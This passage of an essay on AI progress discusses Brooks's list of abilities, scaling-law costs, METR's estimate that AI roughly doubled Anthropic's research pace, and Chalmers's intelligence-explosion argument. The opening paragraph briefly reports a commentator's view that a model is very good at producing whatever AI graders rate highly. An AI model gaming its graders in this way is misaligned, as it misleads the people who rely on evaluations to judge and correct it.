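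Reliability in longer work is a bigger problem, and it involves more than getting facts right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is very poor at working out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought models no longer had. He also found it very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. This is one commentator's view, although he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative. If he is right, the same training that improves a model's scores can make it less dependable.

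### Brooks's seven hard things

Older lists of abilities AI lacked give some idea of how well people can judge what will be hard. Brooks's 2018 list is the best one to check because he gave concrete examples for most of its seven items.

| Ability | Brooks's example | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real perception | Recognising a stop sign with pieces of tape on it | Partly met: driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but altered images can still fool neural networks |
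| Real manipulation | Taking keys out of a pocket, packing mixed orders in a warehouse | Mostly not met, though warehouse robots can pick many kinds of item |
| Reading a book | Supplying the background knowledge that the writer left out | Largely met for ordinary text |
| Diagnosing and repairing things | Noticing that a toilet won't flush, assembling flat-pack furniture | Diagnosis from a description largely met, repair not met |
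| Relating behaviour to maps | Finding the way without GPS, simulating how people would move around a planned hospital ward | Partly met |
| Writing or debugging a program | Explaining a short function whose names are all meaningless | Met |
| Bonding with humans | Empathy in both directions between a person and a robot | People do become attached to chatbots, but no agreed test exists for the other direction |

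Brooks's test for programming was to work out what a one-line function did after every helpful name in it had been replaced by a single letter. The function reversed a list. He sent it to two experienced colleagues, and one of them worked it out. He said AI systems were "about as far away as it is possible to be" from doing the same. Current models explain such functions easily and also score well on much harder work. Claude Opus 5.5 gets 56% on FrontierCode, a private test of whether the people who maintain real software would accept the model's changes.

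Brooks thought the item about maps was the closest, so he had the order badly wrong. Programming turned out to suit language models well, because there was a huge amount of code to learn from and the results are easy to check. Developers built systems that can program by combining text prediction, reinforcement learning and harnesses, none of which began as a theory of programming. Brooks also expected that a tool able to understand his function would send programmers' productivity "through the roof". Nearly every programmer now has these tools in their editor, but according to Narayanan, companies release software only moderately faster.

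Language models have no trouble with short examples like those Brooks gave, such as knowing that a telephone and an electrician are "working" in different senses, but they have more trouble with long professional documents. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on a test using 100 such documents, at only 33.2%. However, a task counts as passed only if the answer meets every one of the experts' criteria, about 13 per document. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about a third of the tasks. The low score is therefore consistent with a model that understands most of what it reads but is not reliable enough to get everything right.

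### Whether passing a test is enough

Brooks expected machines to pass tests and argued that this would prove little. In 1961 a program by James Slagle, a doctoral student at MIT, did better than MIT's first-year students on a calculus exam, but it could do nothing else. Brooks reasoned, much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do about IQ tests, that a good mark is a sign of wider competence in a person but not necessarily in a machine. Sutskever's account of how developers choose their training tasks gives a modern reason to worry that machines' test scores are misleading in this way.

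In *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus reviewed his 2022 objections two years later and marked nearly all of them "still true". Some were easy to check, such as his remark that no radiologist had been replaced, but others were not. He wrote that scaling had improved the measures researchers used without capturing "genuine comprehension", and that machines were still a long way from genuinely understanding language, but he didn't say what a machine would have to do to show genuine comprehension. No result could refute an objection like that, so it can't be used to predict what the next model will fail to do. Marcus has been more specific elsewhere, as in his bet about AGI.

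Slagle's program shows why one exam result can mislead, but it is a poor comparison for a system that also passes exams in law, chemistry and French. Testers can check for shallow success by changing the questions. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' net scores on the published and unpublished questions in its factual test and found an average difference of only 0.2 points, so memorising the published questions can't account for the results. The same method can expose a real weakness, as when a network stops recognising a stop sign because of some tape, which shows that it has learned something narrower than what people mean by a stop sign.

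Brooks's furniture example would be a fair test for both sides. A box arrives at a house that no researcher has visited, and the robot has to take it in, open it without damaging the contents, find the instructions and assemble the furniture. Brooks listed nine steps and said that no robot could do even one of them under those conditions. A language model can now do one, understanding the instructions, if someone shows it the pages. A robot that did all nine with unfamiliar furniture in many unfamiliar houses would be very hard to dismiss as another program like Slagle's, because nobody could have prepared it for those houses.

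## What further progress costs, and whether AI can speed it up

Some of the abilities that models lack might come from making the models bigger, and researchers know fairly well what that costs. In 2020 a group at OpenAI that included Kaplan, who is now at Anthropic, trained language models of many sizes and found that their error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve as they used more computation. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. A common form is

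L = E + A / C^k

where L is the loss (the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text), C is the computation used in training, and A and k are numbers that researchers fit to their results. E is a floor, the error that would remain however good the model was, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next.

Halving the error above the floor requires doubling C^k, which takes 2^(1/k) times as much computation. If k is 0.05, that is 2^20, or about a million times as much. At constant prices, a company that spent $100 million on computation for one model would have to spend about $100 trillion on a model with half the error above the floor, which is close to the world's annual output.

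The exponent of 0.05 is only an illustration. It matches the 2020 curve, but the OpenAI group fitted that curve without a floor. A curve that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 includes a floor and implies an exponent of about 0.15, so halving the error would take only about a hundred times the computation.

### How much better methods save

Developers avoid part of this cost by improving algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI gives the example of filtering the training data. If a method like this cuts the computation needed for a given ability to a third, a developer can spend less to reach that ability, or spend as much as before and get a model that would otherwise have cost three times as much.

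Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the gain from better methods at about sixfold a year. To compare models that had taken different tests, they placed the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties on a single scale. At that rate, better methods alone would provide a millionfold gain in about eight years. If developers also used four times as much computation each year, the combined gain would be 24-fold a year, and a millionfold gain would take under five years.

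| Exponent k | Computation needed to halve the error above the floor | Computation grows fourfold a year | Efficiency grows sixfold a year | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1,000,000 times | 10 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 0.10 | about 1,000 times | 5 years | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.15 | about 100 times | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |

Sixfold is on the high side. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold a year. With threefold gains, the waits in the first row become 12.6 years from efficiency alone and 5.6 years with both.

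Multiplying the two rates also assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful. Researchers had estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main inventions of that period in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Much of the rest seems to appear only in large models. By their figures, given in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, switching from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 6 at 10^15 operations and 28 at 10^17, and by extrapolation about 91 at the scale on which Google introduced the transformer in 2017. If this is typical, a company that stopped increasing its computation would soon gain less from new ideas too.

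Even so, Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computation to recent gains in models' abilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time. Outsiders have usually overestimated how much computation the training took. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

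### Error and ability

A model's error in predicting text, called its loss, is a poor guide to what it can do, so none of the waits in the table is a forecast of general intelligence. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives examples that use AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

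| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same prediction error, or loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. A developer can therefore make a model much more capable without moving along the scaling curve. Halving the loss, on the other hand, would be very expensive and might add little that anyone wants. Nobody has identified a level of loss at which a model becomes generally intelligent, or given a good reason to think there is one.

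### Money, power and data

Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. So far, sales have grown fast enough to help pay for this kind of growth. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But a company that spent $10 billion on computation this year and quadrupled its spending annually would be spending $10 trillion a year in five years, nearly a tenth of the world's annual output.

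Electricity would run short at about the same time. Suppose a developer has a one-gigawatt data centre and wants four times as much computation every year, while chips become 40% more energy-efficient annually, about their recent rate. After five years, the developer would need 1,024 times the computation and about 190 gigawatts, roughly two-fifths of average electricity use in the United States.

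Text is even scarcer. The 2022 DeepMind study found that developers should increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion, so a million times the computation needs about a thousand times the text. A model trained with a million times Llama 3's computation would therefore need 15 quadrillion tokens, up from Llama 3's 15 trillion. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, a fiftieth of that amount. Developers can reuse text, have models write more, or put the computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. These methods work best where a program can check the results.

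Growth in computation will probably slow down well before it reaches a factor of a million. Progress would then depend mainly on how fast researchers can find better methods. Until recently nearly all researchers were people, and companies could add more only by hiring. If AI can do the research, a company can add researchers by running more copies of a model, and each new model improves every copy at once. Progress could then be much faster than a trend fitted to the years when people did the research would predict.

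For a long time, the evidence that AI speeds up research was weak. In a METR trial in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. METR (2026) found that newer tools probably speed them up, but it no longer trusts the method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the later speed-up as 1.04 to 1.2 times, and explains that METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times, which may well be too high.

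### METR's study of Anthropic

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its internal records to see whether AI was speeding up the company's progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and analysed data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for such work, though companies give it free use of their models.

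METR measured the pace of progress using AECI scores, including those of models that Anthropic had not released. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the rate rose from about 15 points a year to about 29. For comparison, GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart. Epoch AI had already found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, so the earlier period was not slow either.

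The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the acceleration is an artefact, or because other companies tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

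Outsiders would find it hard to confirm even the doubling from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks those models could be explained by a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible.

METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation isn't the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If progress is running at 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, which alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use that figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as a basis for new forecasts. The interviews suggest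 how AI speeds up the work. One researcher used to need a day or two to write the code for an idea and now tries many more ideas. Others give AI agents ten ideas at a time and see which ones work.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and said it was removing information that could help its competitors go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company cut "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The trend in benchmark scores, which the 1.9 figure is based on, is public. METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, the figures for important research inputs and much of the evidence on AI's contribution remain confidential. The 80% figure therefore depends on METR's reading of documents that outside readers cannot see, and METR acknowledges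 that many of them have several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is twice the fastest pace sustained without much help from AI, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's models had passed its early warning threshold by mid-July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from this review that Anthropic has crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the review. In a filing in early November, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" cross that threshold.

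### Choosing the right experiment

Writing code faster doesn't help much if the researcher keeps running the wrong experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can choose good ones, using eight open-ended problems typical of AI research. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the result, and the model decides what to try next. Every model works with the same coding agent. Each attempt ends after 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

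They scored each model by how much less experimental computation it needed to match the expert's attempt, so a model that needed half as much would score 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models they tested, scored 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The leading models' score has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

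Another measure from the same experiment doesn't show this sudden acceleration. The quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, including at the end of 2025. Both measures can be right, because results improve more and more slowly as an experiment goes on. Near the end, reaching a slightly better result can take hours of extra computation, so a steady rise in quality produces a rapid rise in computation saved. A company short of chips cares about that saving, but it is weaker evidence that the models' judgement suddenly improved.

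TasteVal also gives the model its problem, whereas a research leader has to decide which problems are worth working on. Models do worse at that. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research and measured how often they agreed with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and about 77% for another researcher. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions well but fell far short on the specific approaches. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar pattern in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly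 failed to choose better questions.

The first two tests reward a model for resembling people. A brilliant proposal that no one else thought of would count as a miss in *IdeaTaste*, and a model that judged proposals better than the researchers do would lose marks in *TASTE*. Still, a model with better judgement would probably recognise most of the proposals that experienced researchers strongly agree are good.

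### The slowest part of the job

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 go on thinking, coding and analysis, and 20 on waiting for experiments to run. AI makes the first part ten times faster and leaves the second alone. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it is only 3.6 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

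Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However large s becomes, the project in the example can never be more than five times faster, because the 20 days of waiting remain. Those 20 days already make up 71% of the shortened project. The modest rise in software releases that Narayanan describes looks like another example.

Those who expect progress to keep accelerating can answer that the 20 days aren't fixed, because a better researcher needs fewer experiments. If a model's choice of experiments saved as much as Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal, the 20 days would shrink to about nine, and the whole project would be six times faster. Researchers can also test more ideas in small models or stop hopeless runs early.

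Economists often use a different formula, in which one input can partly replace another. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes one version from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

progress = labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45

Under this formula, tenfold labour with the same computation gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times the progress, nearly the same as in the 100-day project. Thousandfold labour gives 45 times the progress, whereas Amdahl's law gives just under five. Because the two formulas agree closely at tenfold labour, evidence from a company at about that stage can't show which is right.

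Tadepalli objects that METR gives AI too much credit. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, a sensible company also buys more computation to test them with. If Anthropic increased labour and computation by the same proportion, the formula attributes 55% of the resulting gain to labour and 45% to computation. AI would then account for 44 of METR's 80 percentage points, and the additional computation for 36. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used for training, which is separate from the computation used for experiments.

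Whether this is a correction depends on the question. Anthropic might never have bought the extra chips if AI hadn't given its researchers so many more ideas to test, and in that sense AI caused the whole 80%. Predicting the next few years requires the smaller number, because chips cost money and use power, so a company can't keep adding them at will. The split also assumes that Anthropic could get more research computation at a steady price. If it had to take chips from paying customers, it probably added fewer, and AI would account for more of the 80%.

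METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This would be important evidence against the whole argument if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding may also be true only because Anthropic can still afford more computation for experiments.

### When the easy ideas run out

Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first. Nicholas Bloom and other economists calculated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips still improved at a steady rate for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers. AI companies have kept up their pace in the same way.

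A faster pace of progress is harder to maintain. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 20% more work than the one before. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it doubles about 2.6 times, so the research effort has to grow by 60% a year to maintain the pace. At seven doublings a year, the effort has to grow to more than three and a half times its size each year. No company can hire and train people that quickly, so AI would have to supply the difference by becoming more useful every month. An acceleration that AI started could therefore fade if the models kept improving but not fast enough.

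Cotra uses this reasoning to estimate how much AI must already be helping. If overall progress has doubled in speed while training computation grows no faster than before, the entire increase must come from efficiency. In the example of sixfold efficiency and fourfold computation, a normal year brings a factor of 24. Two years' progress in one means a factor of 24 × 24, or 576. Computation still supplies a factor of 4, so efficiency must supply 144. Measured in doublings, that is 2.8 times the old rate, in line with Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. She then assumes that researchers' work and experimental computation matter about equally. For efficiency to improve two to three times as fast, researchers' work would have to speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Allowing for the easy ideas that are already gone, she estimates that the work would have to go about ten times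 as fast.

Cotra notes that this is surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a roughly 12-fold speed-up. But people have been poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed the tools had made them faster when they had become slower. If the true figure at Anthropic is closer to three, then either progress there has not doubled in speed, or experiments slow researchers much less than Cotra's calculation assumes.

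## Whether human-level AI would lead on to superintelligence

A machine with the full range of human abilities would still be well short of superintelligence, and getting from one to the other is a separate problem. Someone could expect human-level AI in three years but very slow progress after that, or expect it to take a hundred years but lead to superintelligence a month later.

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for a rapid step from human-level AI to superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine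 would be "the last invention that man need ever make". People often leave out his proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it, though Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

Good's argument starts with a machine that is already far more intelligent than any human, so it doesn't explain how human-level AI would lead to one. Good also goes from one improvement to an unlimited series of them with little explanation.

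### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers filled in these steps. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His standard for superintelligence is a machine at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues as follows:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
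3. If there is AI+, there will be superintelligence soon after.

Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest, stops people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Even Brooks, who expects human-level AI to take hundreds of years, could accept all three premises.

Chalmers supports the first premise with the precedent of evolution, as Moravec does, and adds that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because, as Chalmers points out, getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

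His more serious example is brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. A crude copy might think badly and a better one would think well, but even a perfect copy would be only as intelligent as the original. Emulation could therefore produce human-level AI, but going beyond that would require another method. Chalmers thinks emulations would still help, because people could run them faster, modify them or study them to learn how thinking works.

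It is less clear whether today's methods are extendible in this sense. Pretraining teaches a network to predict what people have written, and a program that perfectly predicted an average chess player's moves would play only as well as that player. Reinforcement learning is not tied to human performance in this way. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. A year later, its successor AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing against itself and beat that version 100 games to none. The developers could replace imitation with an extendible method because the rules of Go determine who has won. This would be much harder for work that nobody can score reliably.

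### When gains build up and when they fade

The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and the gains compound. Chalmers regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one to attack. If the thesis is false, a 10% gain might lead to only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on.

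The table shows what happens in four cases. Intelligence starts at 1, and the first gain is always 10%.

| Size of each gain compared with the last | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 20 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half (10%, 5%, 2.5%…) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 | Levels off at 1.21 |
| Nine-tenths (10%, 9%, 8.1%…) | 1.48 | 1.88 | 2.35 | Levels off at 2.65 |
| The same (10%, 10%, 10%…) | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 | Grows without limit |
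| A fifth larger (10%, 12%, 14.4%…) | 2.00 | 9.5 | 86,000 | Grows faster and faster |

If each gain in intelligence is a fixed fraction of the one before, growth always levels off, but it can do so at almost any level. If each gain were 99% as large as the last, intelligence would level off at about 17,000 times its starting value. Whether diminishing returns would prevent superintelligence therefore depends on how quickly they diminish, which nobody has measured for machines above human level.

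Chalmers expects good returns from improvements in design ability. He argues that even among people, relatively small differences in this ability have large effects, since Turing helped invent the computer and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing's ability to design machines may have been very far above average, and he also had unusual training and opportunities. The history of computer chips, in which each doubling has needed more researchers, is evidence against good returns.

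The figures also make sense only if intelligence can be measured on a scale. On a scale that adds one point for every tenfold increase, the machines in the third row improve by a steady 0.04 points per generation, which would not usually be called an explosion. Chalmers admits that the argument fails on some measures, but replies that the measure should match our ordinary sense of what counts as far more intelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would doubt that this ordinary sense is reliable enough to guide the choice of measure.

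Chalmers has a better answer, which doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, if better programmers can build systems that program better still. Improving that ability must also improve something we care about, such as scientific reasoning. If both conditions hold, scientific reasoning will explode too. This argument works even if there is no single scale of intelligence, but it could fail if successive machines became ever better at building AI systems and no better at curing diseases or settling wars. Chalmers calls it an open question whether other abilities would improve too, though he suspects that enough of them would to make the explosion interesting.

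On this version, a system that was worse than people at most things could still start the process if it was good enough at improving AI. In 2010 Chalmers thought it wasn't obvious that such systems would exist. METR's estimate that AI has helped to nearly double the pace of progress at Anthropic makes the possibility much easier to take seriously, although people there still direct the work.

Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is a lack of will. People might ban the research, or an AI+ might conclude that building a successor was against its interests.

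### How much room there is above us

Superintelligence would be impossible if people were already about as intelligent as anything can be. Chalmers finds this implausible because it would be surprising if evolution had reached the upper limit so recently. Goertzel likewise considers the human level arbitrary. The brain has to pass through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 120 metres a second. Engineers designing a computer don't face these constraints.

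Chess is the clearest precedent. Deep Blue beat the world champion thirty years after the program that beat Dreyfus, and programs kept improving past the level of the best players without any noticeable pause. Go programs also passed the best players, and were far ahead of them within about a year.

But how far machines can surpass humans varies a great deal from task to task. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. "Checkers Is Solved" proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and a program that plays perfectly cannot improve. The best chess programs usually draw with each other from the normal starting position, which suggests that they too are approaching a limit, though one well above human play.

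Other limits come from the world. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measurements a thousand times as accurate would then extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. A superintelligent forecaster would need better instruments too, and even these would help less and less. A machine could still exceed the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, but at some it might not be far ahead.

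Gradual improvement could also get stuck at a design that no small change would improve, even though much better designs exist. Chalmers answers that intelligent systems can vary in so many ways that there is usually another way to improve them, and that designers can also jump to a promising design quite different from the current one. Jumping helps only if designers can recognise such a design before they have built it.

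### Waiting for experiments

Some forecasts of an explosion depend on speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, supposed in 1996 that computers double in speed after every two years of research, as the researchers experience it. Once machines do the research, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. The total is

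2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

for an infinite number of doublings. Chalmers adds that physics would stop the process somewhere, but perhaps only at speeds far beyond ours.

The timeline becomes much longer if part of each step can't be sped up. Suppose every generation also needs six months of physical work, such as making new chips. The first ten generations then take nine years, and each later one takes about six months. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, or about 28 years, compared with less than four years without the delays.

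Medicine has longer delays than this. Hassabis said at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in February 2026 that a new drug takes ten years on average, according to IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026). He hopes AI will reduce this to months or even weeks. AI might find a good compound that quickly, but doctors would still need several years to see how the drug affected patients.

Defenders of the idea of an intelligence explosion can reply that most experiments in AI research run on computers, so slow physical experiments would limit what a superintelligence could do more than they would delay its creation. That seems right for improvements in software, but it is less convincing for robots and anything that requires new chip factories.

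Slow experiments might also produce superintelligence without an explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* divides the usual prediction into three claims: the general intelligence of machines will grow, its growth will accelerate, and this will cause a sharp break in human history. In the example with six-month delays, the machines still become a hundred times as intelligent, but governments and companies have nearly three decades to respond.

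### Brooks's charge

Brooks complained in 2018 that those who predict superintelligence have "no idea" how anyone will build it and "just know that it is going to happen soon". That is a fair criticism of people who give confident dates. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

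Good made a much better guess about the design, expecting the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Of later machines, he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His argument didn't require him to know. A beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without being able to predict any of its moves. Similarly, someone can argue, without knowing how, that a sufficiently good designer would improve on its own design.

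However, Brooks's objection still counts against the second premise. Whether a method can be extended depends on its details, so nobody can check in advance that an unknown method for reaching human-level AI could be extended beyond that level. Chalmers conceded in 2010 that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Developers now have methods that they extend every few months, but people still supply many of the new ideas, and it matters a great deal whether AI could supply them instead.

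### Hassabis's 1911 test

Hassabis has proposed testing this ability by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could work out general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. IISc quotes him as calling this a true test of full AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. In February he thought such a system was still a few years away.

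The system would have a lot to work with. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turned by about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein still needed four years, and help with the mathematics from Marcel Grossmann, to combine these into general relativity. A cutoff of 1904, before special relativity, would make the test harder.

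Marking the answer would be fairly easy. In general relativity, a planet's orbit turns during each revolution by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how far the orbit is from a circle. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury goes round the sun 415 times a century, and 415 × 0.1035 is 43.

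Hassabis chose a theory because he wants AI to do more than solve problems that people have set. In heise's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he calls for groundbreaking new conjectures and says solving an existing one isn't enough. The mathematical results of 2026 don't show whether AI can do that, because people still chose the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, as VentureBeat notes in *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

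Zahavy (2026), one of Hassabis's researchers, thinks language models can't pass the test. *LLMs can’t jump* distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction works out the consequences of given rules, induction finds a rule that fits many examples, and abduction invents an explanation. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and he couldn't deduce his starting assumptions because he deduced everything else from them. Zahavy accepts that a current model could probably do the deductions if someone gave it those assumptions, but considers it "structurally incapable" of inventing them.

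The history of Dreyfus's predictions is a reason to be wary of claims like that. A system might also need less of a leap if it could propose thousands of theories and calculate Mercury's orbit from each. But there are so many possible theories that it would still need some way to judge which were worth trying.

Early attempts to get AI to make "Einstein-style" scientific breakthroughs have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article, summarises a *Nature* report on several of them. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900, then gave it descriptions of some puzzling observations and Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it usually imitated the language of the period. Nick Levine and colleagues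 trained a model on text from before 1930, and it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Later knowledge had probably leaked into the training text, because historical documents often carry the wrong date.

These attempts show that the test is hard to run fairly. Describing the lift gives away part of the answer, and a single misdated textbook could give away all of it. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because people had written far less by 1911 than they have now, and a model trained on so little text might be too weak to reason well about anything.

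Testers can avoid the leaks by inventing the laws themselves. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, did this in an experiment described in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). It put language models in five virtual worlds, each governed by about five rules unlike those on Earth, and let them experiment with simulated instruments for up to 24 hours. GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the worlds of ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three. The scoring was generous, since ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong rules. The results are evidence that models can discover some rules they couldn't have read about, although finding a few rules in a small world is much easier than inventing a theory of gravity.

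The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues got a more discouraging result in July. According to 张, they took a model trained on orbits and gave it several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different incorrect law for each system.

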